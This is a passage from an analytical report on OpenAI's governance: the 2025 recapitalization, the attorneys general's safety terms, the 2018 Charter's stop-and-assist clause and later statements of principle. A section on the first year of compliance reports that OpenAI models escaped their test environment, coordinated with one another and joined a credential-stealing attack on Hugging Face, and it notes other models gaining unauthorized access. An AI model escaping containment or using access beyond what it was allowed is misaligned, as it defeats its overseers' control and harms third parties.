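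Not For Private Gain replied that control was the most valuable thing the nonprofit had. A charity whose purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone can influence the outcome by controlling one of the few companies likely to build it, in a way that no grant budget would allow. The coalition's April 2025 letter cites two cases fairly similar to OpenAI's plan. In 2002 a Pennsylvania court blocked the charitable trust that controlled Hershey Foods, the chocolate maker, from selling its controlling stake, because even a price above the market rate would not have made up for the loss. In a 1977 California case, the nonprofit that ran Queen of Angels Hospital wanted to lease the hospital and spend the proceeds on clinics. The court held that the new use had to fit the charity's purpose, however desirable the clinics might be.

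The December 2024 plan would have been easier to defend under the 2015 certificate. OpenAI's purpose then was to provide funding, which a rich grant-maker could have done as long as the grants went to AI research. In 2020, OpenAI redefined its purpose as achieving an outcome, which made giving up control harder to justify.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI changed its plan, announcing in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) that the nonprofit would keep control and that the PBC would have the same mission. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. In a letter to employees on the same page, Altman wrote that OpenAI still wanted to convert its subsidiary because making its services available to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions. He added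 that the profit cap had made sense when it seemed that one AGI project might dominate, but not when there were many good ones, so OpenAI would adopt a "normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

The profit cap would be removed, and the coalition did not think nonprofit control alone was enough. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the existing subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission above everything else, whereas a PBC's directors by default only have to balance it against other interests. The terms the attorneys general eventually obtained change that default, but only for decisions about safety and security.

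OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, which became the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft had invested $13.8 billion and ended up with 27%, and it kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services.

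The table condenses a comparison of the three arrangements by Not For Private Gain.

| | Structure of 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Full control | Votes of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
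| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the cap | 9–19% | 26%, plus the warrant |

### What the two states required

California's terms are in a contract with OpenAI, and Delaware's are in a formal statement that its attorney general does not object. Each contains 20 commitments, and nearly all of them match. Delaware had been reviewing OpenAI's plans since October 2024 and hired its own lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to help. California Attorney General Bonta said his office had investigated for a year and a half and secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

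Under the agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office (2025), the PBC must have the same mission as the nonprofit and can't amend it without the nonprofit's written approval. The PBC also needs approval to sell the company or create shares that can vote for directors, either of which could make the mission article irrelevant without amending it.

The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before changing its mission, and the 21 days don't start until the notice contains every material fact. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. He can't veto the change, so he would have to go to court to block it, and he would have those 21 days to prepare.

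All of this depends on the nonprofit keeping a special class of PBC shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. The nonprofit's board decides whether to give up those shares, and if it did, it would lose its power to approve changes to the mission. Giving them up would presumably count as a change of control, which also requires 21 days' notice.

Under the most unusual term, the PBC's directors must "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This rule replaces the three-way balancing that the law normally expects of a PBC's board. OpenAI had to put it in the PBC's certificate, using a Delaware provision that lets a certificate depart from the default rules on how a board runs a company.

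The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can order precautions and halt a release, even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee had these powers before the recapitalization, but the PBC is a separate company with its own board, so the agreement requires a contract giving the committee the right to approve the PBC's safety decisions. The committee's chair can't be a PBC director, but he can attend all of the PBC's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

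Other terms are meant to provide oversight of OpenAI. The PBC must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates "its progress toward its mission". Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. The PBC must supply the nonprofit with the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Within a year, at least one nonprofit director besides the committee's chair had to be someone who doesn't sit on the PBC's board.

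The agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing. It sets no penalty for a breach, so the most likely remedy would be a court order to comply. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that what OpenAI had told him was accurate and complete, so a serious misstatement could reopen the whole transaction.

### The $500 million delay under the mission-only rule

The earlier example shows the rule's effect more clearly. Three more months of testing would cost the company $500 million in lost sales, while an incident would cost the company $20 billion and outsiders $80 billion. I'll also assume, again with an invented number, that having the model three months sooner would be worth $200 million to the public beyond what people pay for it.

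If the chance of an incident is 0.5%, half the earlier figure, the expected harm is $100 million to the company and $400 million to everyone else. An ordinary corporation's directors would compare the company's $100 million with the $500 million in sales lost by delaying, and would release the model. A PBC board that gave every dollar equal weight would compare $500 million of expected harm with a delay that costs $700 million ($500 million in sales and $200 million to the public), and would also release. Under the mission-only rule, the directors must ignore both the lost sales and the company's own losses from an incident, since both are stockholders' money. They would compare $400 million of expected harm to outsiders with $200 million of lost benefit to the public, and would delay.

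So the rule matters, mostly for small risks that would fall largely on other people. It can also favour early release. If releasing a model early would benefit the public by $1 billion, for example by helping hospitals, a board that considered only the mission would release it.

Directors could still count money under this rule by treating it as a way of serving the mission. Altman argued for the recapitalization by saying that benefiting everyone takes hundreds of billions of dollars. A director could agree to ignore the stockholders' interests and still argue that OpenAI would have spent the lost $500 million on computing power for the mission. If the directors counted only half of it that way, delay would cost the mission $450 million, and they would release the model after all. The text of the rule doesn't clearly forbid this reasoning. Someone would have to see the board's records to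 find out whether directors had used it, and Not For Private Gain has asked the attorneys general to make the safety committee document its decisions as it makes them.

### Arguments about the outcome

Not For Private Gain considers the mission-only rule the most important thing the attorneys general won, and it welcomed the committee's power over releases and the nonprofit's larger stake. It also thinks state oversight could be more active in practice than before, even though the nonprofit controls less. An attorney general can now check specific promises and hold regular meetings, but previously would have had to decide to investigate.

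The coalition's main worry, which Ebrahim shares, is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. The nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss the PBC's board means little if the directors would be dismissing themselves. The coalition also notes that OpenAI might want the nonprofit to have this power for a less flattering reason, to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit for that purpose.

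The PBC's other shareholders also have some power over the board, because a two-thirds vote of the shares can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months. I think this is a smaller threat than it sounds. If votes are proportional to stakes and the nonprofit votes its 26% against removal, removal would need about 90% of the remaining shares, which is impossible without Microsoft. The threat would grow if OpenAI issued more shares and the nonprofit's percentage shrank.

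The coalition also objects to what the agreement leaves undefined. Nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices knows exactly which decisions count as "safety and security", because neither the contract that gives the committee its approval right nor the 2024 board resolution that sets out its authority is public. The rule probably does not cover lobbying against a safety law, and perhaps does not cover a military contract. A narrow definition would leave most of the company's decisions under the ordinary balancing test.

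The coalition calls the nonprofit's loss of its right to govern AGI "poignant." Under the old structure, OpenAI could have built AGI and decided not to sell it, and Microsoft would have had no claim to it. Now the nonprofit can influence AGI only through its safety powers and its right to appoint directors. The coalition is also concerned about the warrant, because it rewards the nonprofit for rapid growth and could bias the safety committee against caution.

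OpenAI argues that it needs enormous investment to make AGI available to everyone, that investors want ordinary shares, and that the nonprofit still controls the company and now has the wealth to do a great deal of good. Jennings, whose office had opposed the first plan, endorsed the final one as requiring "primacy for safety and security".

The comparison also makes the old structure look somewhat stronger than it was. The nonprofit had full control on paper in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. A narrower power that the board can actually use might be worth more, and the safety committee's power to delay a single model is much easier to use than the power to fire Altman.

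*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, is more pessimistic about all these arrangements. It compares OpenAI with Anthropic and Google and concludes that the companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest", whatever their legal form. "Any" is too strong, since OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models, but the claim that commercial pressure overwhelms legal form in the long run is hard to dismiss. The first year's evidence on OpenAI is thin and mixed.

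### The first year of compliance

Not For Private Gain reviewed all 20 commitments in September 2026. It judged OpenAI compliant on five, including the identical missions and the committee's power to halt releases. It presumed compliance on eight more because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially noncompliant and the other four as partial, uncertain or not yet due. An outsider could therefore confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments, partly because the agreement leaves so much to private contracts and meetings.

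On September 9, 2026, the Foundation kept one of the promises that was not yet due by appointing Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on AI safety, as its second director who doesn't sit on the PBC's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a hostile review of the first year, says this came at the last minute, though the deadline was seven weeks away. Its larger point about the overlap between the boards is fair, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both. They include David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July and whose companies are OpenAI customers.

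The AI safety section of the same review is headed "Removed safety from its mission." That is accurate for OpenAI's tax return, but the company has not changed the mission in either certificate since the recapitalization.

It's harder to say whether a majority of the PBC's directors are independent, as the agreement requires, because the PBC's board decides who counts as independent. Altman is the only director who works for the company. But according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the agreement with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, fellow director Adam D'Angelo, and Brockman own shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares.

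The public knows little about the safety committee, and most of that comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Kolter testified that, besides the two formal delays, the committee had often asked for more information before its final review, and that this had also held up models. He did not say which models or why. The committee consists of part-time directors, and as of September there was no public sign that it had any staff of its own, or that the Foundation had a chief executive. Taylor testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That description fits the nonprofit in the abandoned 2024 plan, but it leaves out the power of the nonprofit's committee to stop a release.

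Even as a grant-maker, the Foundation has started slowly. It gave about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes. In March 2026 it announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of a stake that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. A private foundation would have to pay out roughly 5% a year. Some delay is understandable, because nearly all the Foundation's wealth is in hard-to-sell shares of one unlisted company.

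The hardest test so far was a security incident. In the spring of 2026, models that OpenAI was training escaped their restricted test environment and reached the internet. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In July, around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 and advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed one of OpenAI's servers on July 4, and three days later the tests were running again with a patch in place. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and it disclosed this on July 21.

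Not For Private Gain says that these decisions may have violated the mission-only rule. The public record doesn't establish a violation, because the rule governs what directors consider and the record shows decisions by staff. The PBC's directors may never have discussed whether to resume the tests. If they didn't, OpenAI complied with the letter of the rule, which doesn't cover decisions that staff make without the directors. The agreement gives the safety committee oversight of "safety and security processes and practices", which should include how the company confines its models in tests, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. In August the company also paused some training and evaluation of its next model, Astra, and promised new safeguards.

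By early September, California's attorney general had announced an investigation of the incident. He could sue under the agreement, use his authority over charities to ask whether the nonprofit's directors did their job, or seek penalties under SB 53 if OpenAI failed to follow its published safety framework. The SB 53 case would probably be the easiest, since he would not have to prove what a director was thinking.

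OpenAI's first public report on progress toward the mission should answer some of these questions, but the company had not published one by early September 2026. The agreement requires reports "at least annually" without setting a date for the first, so the end of October 2026 was the natural deadline, though perhaps not a strict one. The agreement also does not specify what a report must contain. Not For Private Gain has asked for the definition of "safety and security", the committee's role before the Hugging Face attack, and an explanation of how directors manage their two sets of duties. A report that only described people who have benefited from ChatGPT might also satisfy the agreement's wording.

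The company's next important document will probably be an S-1, the registration statement for selling shares to the public. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, but it doesn't appear to have published an S-1. Lévesque's report cites Anthropic's S-1 for that company's losses but relies on the data provider PitchBook and press articles for OpenAI's. A company can submit drafts to the Securities and Exchange Commission confidentially and publish them as little as 15 days before it starts pitching to investors, so the S-1's mission wording may not be public until shortly before the sale. The S-1 should also reveal whether the nonprofit's Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing. OpenAI would also have to tell investors that its directors are not allowed to consider their interests on safety and security, and explain which decisions that covers.

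## The OpenAI Charter of 2018 and the principles of 2026

The California agreement also covers the OpenAI Charter, which OpenAI wrote before it had any investors. The agreement's fourth paragraph requires OpenAI Group PBC to publish the Charter, which first appeared in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). The Charter contains the phrase "safe and beneficial AGI" and a promise to drop out of the race to build AGI under certain conditions. In April 2026 Sam Altman published a new set of principles without that promise, and some news outlets reported that OpenAI had abandoned the promise. Months later, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website and still contained it.

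### Four principles, some firmer than others

After stating the mission, OpenAI writes in the Charter that it "will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI" and will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". So the Charter makes safety part of fulfilling the mission, which the short sentence in the tax return doesn't do. OpenAI defines neither "safe" nor "beneficial".

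The first of the four principles, "broadly distributed benefits", covers using OpenAI's influence over AGI for everyone's good and minimizing conflicts of interest. "Long-term safety" covers safety research and the promise to give way to another project. Under "technical leadership", OpenAI argues that it has to build cutting-edge systems because policy work and advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. "Cooperative orientation" covers working with other institutions and providing public goods, such as published research.

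The Charter has fewer than twenty sentences, and about a third of them contain an unhedged promise. The table sorts the main ones.

| What OpenAI wrote | Kind of sentence | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| It will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first | Firm promise, undefined conditions | Only after settling what the conditions mean |
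| It will "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" | Firm promise | Compare insiders' shareholdings with OpenAI's contracts |
| It will do the research "required to make AGI safe" | Firm promise | Look at staff and spending, though nobody knows how much is required |
| It will avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power" | Firm promise, vague standard | Hard to check without a meaning for "unduly" |
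| It will "attempt" to build safe and beneficial AGI | Hedged | Any serious effort is enough |
| It will "strive to lead" in areas that fit its mission | Hedged | Any serious effort is enough |
| It "must be on the cutting edge" to be effective | Belief | OpenAI can be wrong about this but can't break it |

The promise about conflicts of interest is the easiest to test, and the evidence doesn't look good for OpenAI. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About $1.7 billion of that is in Helion Energy, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity. OpenAI could reply that it promised to minimize conflicts, which it can do by keeping Altman out of the relevant decisions, but a company trying hard to minimize conflicts would probably have fewer.

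The Charter also includes the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Publishing this on a web page doesn't create a fiduciary duty, but the statement is close to true for the nonprofit's directors, who owe their duties to a mission that benefits everyone. For the PBC's directors, it is true only on matters of safety and security.

OpenAI was more careful about openness. It wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research "today", and that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this. Its later secrecy therefore broke no promise in the Charter, though it conflicted with an earlier promise to share its capabilities, which OpenAI cut from its 2018 tax return.

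### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI's 2018 Charter said the company feared late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It committed OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came "close to building AGI before we do". The reasoning is that a leader with a rival right behind it could lose its lead by taking three months for testing. If the rival drops out and lends its researchers, the leader has more time and more people to work on safety.

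"Value-aligned" most naturally means that the other project shares OpenAI's mission, but OpenAI has not explained how closely it must do so. A strict reader could exclude any company with shareholders, which would now include OpenAI, while a lenient one could accept any developer that publishes a statement about benefiting humanity, as nearly all of them do. It is also unclear whether "safety-conscious" refers to a company's published policies, its spending on research or its record of incidents.

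OpenAI quantified only "close", writing that a "typical triggering condition might be" a better than even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. This is only an example, and "might" leaves OpenAI free to choose another threshold. Success presumably means building AGI as the Charter defines it. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of that, and OpenAI would have to estimate it for a competitor whose unreleased models it can't see.

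The words "before we do" are also ambiguous. Suppose that OpenAI has a 70% chance of building AGI within two years and a rival has a 60% chance. (These numbers and the ones in the next paragraph are invented.) The rival meets the example condition. OpenAI has to stop competing if the clause covers any rival that is close to AGI before OpenAI has built it, but not if it covers only a rival that is ahead of OpenAI. The second reading fits the purpose better, since it would make little sense for the leader to give way to the runner-up.

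The example condition also works badly when there are many competitors, which is the situation OpenAI was worried about. If three rivals each have an independent 30% chance of building AGI within two years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But no single rival's chance is above 50%, so OpenAI doesn't have to stop competing with any of them.

The Charter says only that "we" will make the decision. In 2018 "we" was a nonprofit without investors. Today the decision would presumably fall to the PBC's board. The clause appears under "long-term safety", which suggests that stopping should count as a safety and security issue, and on those issues the directors must consider only the mission. If OpenAI classified stopping as business strategy, the directors could also weigh the stockholders' losses, which would be very large. The nonprofit would probably have a say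 in either case, because the PBC needs its written approval to sell material assets, and substantial assistance might well involve handing over models.

OpenAI has not published any procedure for applying the clause. It left the "specifics" to "case-by-case agreements", which was reasonable in 2018, when it couldn't know who the other project would be or what help it would need, but is less reasonable now that the main competitors are well known. The coalition Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in November 2025 to disclose how it would put the clause into practice. It asked again in September 2026, noting that OpenAI had given "little public indication" of how it regards the obligation.

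OpenAI has reasons to avoid writing a procedure. Someone at the company would have to rate competitors' values and keep forecasts of their progress, and those records could end up in court. A company preparing to sell shares would also have to warn buyers about a rule that might require it to stop competing.

### Whether the clause already applies

The argument that the conditions have been met, or nearly met, relies mostly on OpenAI's own forecasts. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If OpenAI is that close, its nearest competitors are unlikely to be more than two years behind, so at least one of them should have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

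Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, is the obvious candidate. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman quickly endorsed it. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then disclosed that the company had spent several weeks working with Anthropic and Google to "prioritize safety". After that, OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that these companies are not safety-conscious.

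OpenAI's best answer is that it isn't behind. Altman's forecast was about OpenAI's own system, so if he is right, no rival has come close to AGI before OpenAI has. This answer works only if the clause is limited to rivals that are ahead of OpenAI, which is the more sensible reading.

OpenAI could also answer that what Altman would call AGI may fall short of the Charter's definition. In June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its own researchers. Such a system would be extraordinary but still some way from outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Someone who takes the June forecast as OpenAI's considered view could reasonably doubt that any project has an even chance of AGI by late 2028.

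A rival's safety record might disqualify it too. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, after the companies accidentally left them in an environment without proper isolation. But this argument is weak coming from OpenAI, because the coalition considers OpenAI's own incident arguably the most serious of these. The clause also requires a rival to be conscious of safety, which is a lower standard than having no failures.

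A deeper objection is that the clause was written for a race between two projects. Altman argued for removing the profit cap because there are now many good AGI projects, and that point applies here too. Google and others would keep going if OpenAI stopped to help Anthropic, so Anthropic would gain little time for testing. A defender could reply that removing one of the strongest competitors would still slow the race somewhat, and that OpenAI didn't write an exception for a race among many projects.

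In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development in violation of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against agreements that restrain trade. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

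A company is generally free to stop making a product on its own. The legal risk comes from agreeing with a competitor to stop, and OpenAI planned to settle the details of stop-and-assist through agreements with the competitor. A merger or a government waiver might remove that risk, but OpenAI could also use it as an excuse to do nothing.

At least one rival plausibly meets the two-year condition if Altman's forecast is right, but it probably doesn't meet the condition of being ahead of OpenAI. Outsiders can't be much more certain than that, because OpenAI hasn't explained how it would judge either condition.

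### "Our principles"

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* under its chief executive's name (Altman, 2026). *Our principles* repeats the mission and lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.

Democratization means resisting the concentration of power by giving people access to AI and by making key decisions through democratic processes, not just within AI companies. Empowerment means that OpenAI will give users wide latitude while minimizing harm, and will relax restrictions as evidence accumulates. Universal prosperity means spreading the gains, which Altman thinks will require cheap and abundant computing power and perhaps new economic policies. Resilience means preparing society for risks such as engineered pathogens and cyberattacks. Adaptability means that OpenAI will change its positions as it learns.

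The new text is more than twice as long as the Charter, but it uses "AGI" only twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter. "Commit" or "committed" appears five times in the Charter and once in the new text, in Altman's closing line about "doing our part to make the future better than the past". The new text also leaves out the Charter's fiduciary duty to humanity and its promise about conflicts of interest.

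Altman does not mention the stop-and-assist clause. The nearest equivalent is his expectation that OpenAI will at times have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This covers more situations than the old clause, since it doesn't require a rival to be ahead, and it names governments as partners. But it is much weaker, because it is an expectation rather than a commitment, and OpenAI would resume its work afterwards.

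The technology news site The Decoder reads the principles as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. Altman does say that OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power follow from its belief in universal prosperity. The Decoder also points out that he contrasts control by a few companies with broad access for users, but leaves out a third option, many competing providers. OpenAI could therefore satisfy his version of decentralization even if everyone depended on it.

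Altman also promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The new principles are not a good start, because he never mentions the Charter in them or explains how the two documents relate. The only past decision he revisits is OpenAI's reluctance to release GPT-2, which he now calls "a misplaced worry".

The omission helps explain why some of the coverage was wrong. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, treated the two documents as successive versions of the same text and reported that OpenAI "will no longer step aside" for a safety-conscious project. The heise online headline, *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), went further. But the mission sentence is the same in both documents, and OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, with the clause intact,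 and Not For Private Gain confirmed in September that the Charter and the clause were still there. No later report suggests that OpenAI has removed them, and doing so would breach the agreement with California.

Both outlets were right that the emphasis had changed. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "five core principles" guide its work, and linked to the new list rather than the Charter. AGI was becoming less important in OpenAI's contracts too. Willison noticed that, a day after Altman's post, Microsoft and OpenAI appeared to have ended the term under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once somebody achieved AGI.

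OpenAI therefore has two sets of principles for the same mission. The company talks about the 2026 principles, but the attorneys general negotiated over the 2018 Charter.

### What the attorneys general could do with the Charter

Until the recapitalization, the Charter had contractual force inside OpenAI. The for-profit subsidiary's operating agreement, which Not For Private Gain quotes, put the mission and "the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" above profit. The public couldn't enforce that agreement, but a manager who stopped competing under the clause could have cited it if investors complained.

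The agreement with the California Attorney General now covers the Charter in a single sentence: the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Read narrowly, this only requires OpenAI to keep the web page up. Read more broadly, it is also an assurance that the PBC will use the principles, and the attorney general relied on OpenAI's assurances when he agreed not to object to the recapitalization.

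The states probably had the broader reading in mind. The Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's commitment as including "the PBC using the principles" in the Charter. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions", which suggests that OpenAI promised more than to maintain a web page.

Not For Private Gain agrees that the concession matters and considers OpenAI to have recommitted to the clause. But it adds that the clause isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to legally bind the company. The rules on the nonprofit's approval and the 21 days' notice to California don't mention edits to the Charter either.

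If OpenAI took the Charter page down, California's attorney general would have an easy case, and a court could order the company to restore it. An edit that deleted only the stop-and-assist clause would be harder to challenge. The agreement refers to the Charter "as published at" its web address, which could mean the text of October 2025 or whatever is there on a given day. The attorney general would argue for the 2025 text, since otherwise OpenAI could replace the Charter with a blank page and still comply. OpenAI could answer that parties who want to fix a document's wording usually attach a copy, which these parties did not do.

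Enforcement would be hardest if OpenAI left the clause in place and ignored it. A judge would have to decide that a particular rival was value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to AGI, without a definition of any of these terms. The judge would then have to order OpenAI to negotiate an agreement with that rival, which might not want the help, and courts are reluctant to enforce promises to work out a deal later.

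Charity law is more promising, because it applies to the nonprofit's directors. Not For Private Gain uses the Charter as evidence of what the mission means, namely that AGI should go well for everyone whether or not OpenAI builds it. An attorney general could ask the directors whether they have ever discussed a rival meeting the conditions, and what evidence they looked at. Directors who had considered the question and reasonably decided that no rival qualified would be fairly safe under the duty of care, but those who had never raised it would be in a weaker position.

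Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", but neither attorney general has publicly accused OpenAI of ignoring the clause. The Charter's practical value is that it gives them a reason to ask OpenAI about the clause.

### The November 2026 statement on human control

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and they give this as a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Twelve days earlier, Altman had told The New York Times that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He and Brockman agreed on that but not on the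 risks and safeguards.

The strongest line is that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control of the future in the process. OpenAI calls this a commitment that every leading AI company should be willing to make. It proposes that companies agree on shared limits, which could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

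OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), and lower is better. A model that gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 would have a perplexity of about 5.7, meaning it was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely words.

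The measure is precise and takes little compute, but it would be easy to get around. Developers can make a model much better at practical tasks through further training or by giving it tools, without making it better at predicting text. Two companies' scores are also comparable only if they use the same test passages and neither has trained on them. And a perplexity score doesn't measure how capable a model is relative to people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit.

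Human control is a substantive addition to the mission's wording. An AI system that took over and governed wisely might well "benefit all of humanity", so the mission sentence does not rule it out, but Altman and Brockman do. Altman and Pachocki had already written in June that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control", and had called for an international organization that could help slow development when necessary. But they did not say then that OpenAI would rather not build the technology at all.

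The statement also differs from the Charter on racing. In 2018, OpenAI promised to drop out if a suitable rival got ahead, which it could do alone. In 2026, it wants everyone to accept the same limits so that cautious companies are not left behind. Altman and Brockman point out that pausing training in September came "at a real competitive cost". With many companies close to the frontier, shared limits would probably do more for safety than one company's withdrawal. But they are much harder to achieve, and OpenAI can blame other companies if they never happen.

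The antitrust problem is arguably worse here, because the September plaintiffs are complaining about this kind of agreement, in which competitors cap the quality of their products. Government rules would avoid that problem, and Altman asked the UN Security Council in September for shared international standards. According to Constantin, however, the November statement leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

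The statement does not change the mission in either certificate of incorporation, and it has the same legal status as any other post on OpenAI's website. A director applying the mission-only rule could cite it as a reason to halt a project, and an attorney general could cite it as OpenAI's view of what the mission requires. OpenAI could make the commitment binding by adding it to the PBC's certificate, with the nonprofit's approval, but Altman and Brockman did not propose that.

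## Musk v. Altman: a founding mission in court

One of OpenAI's founders has sued it over its mission, though neither California's nor Delaware's attorney general has. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, started OpenAI in 2015 with Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. He gave it tens of millions of dollars and left its board in February 2018. In August 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman in federal court in Oakland, California, and that November he added Microsoft as a defendant. He claimed that he had relied on OpenAI's stated mission when he donated, that his donations had created a charitable trust, and that Altman and Brockman had breached it by turning the charity into a business that made them rich. He lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue, and neither the jury nor the judge decided whether anyone had betrayed the mission.

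Musk relied on trust law in the end because he no longer had any contract claims. OpenAI (2025), in a motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial, counted 26 claims in his suit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed about half of them, including breach of an express contract. Musk dropped his implied-contract claim in October 2025. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, reported the following April that he had also dropped his fraud claims. That left breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that fairly belongs to someone else), and a claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped with the breach.

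### How a donation can create a trust

In a charitable trust, a person called the settlor gives property to a recipient who must use it for a charitable purpose. Under California law, the plaintiff has to prove that the settlor showed an intention to create a trust, that there was property to put in it, and that the purpose was charitable. The settlor doesn't have to sign a formal deed or use the word "trust", so emails can be enough if they show the intention clearly.

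Musk had given money, and AI research for the public's benefit can easily be charitable, so the two sides fought over whether he gave the money for a specific purpose. They argued from the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of American trust law that judges often follow. Under it, a gift to a hospital creates a trust if it is for medical research, but not if it is for the hospital's general purposes.

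OpenAI argued that Musk had given for general purposes. It said the only restrictions his lawyers had identified came from the certificate of incorporation, the OpenAI Charter and other public documents, and that documents like those apply to every charitable donation. If a published mission were enough to restrict a gift, any donor could sue whenever a charity strayed from it. OpenAI accepted that the law dedicates a charity's assets to the purposes in its certificate, but said enforcing this was the attorney general's job.

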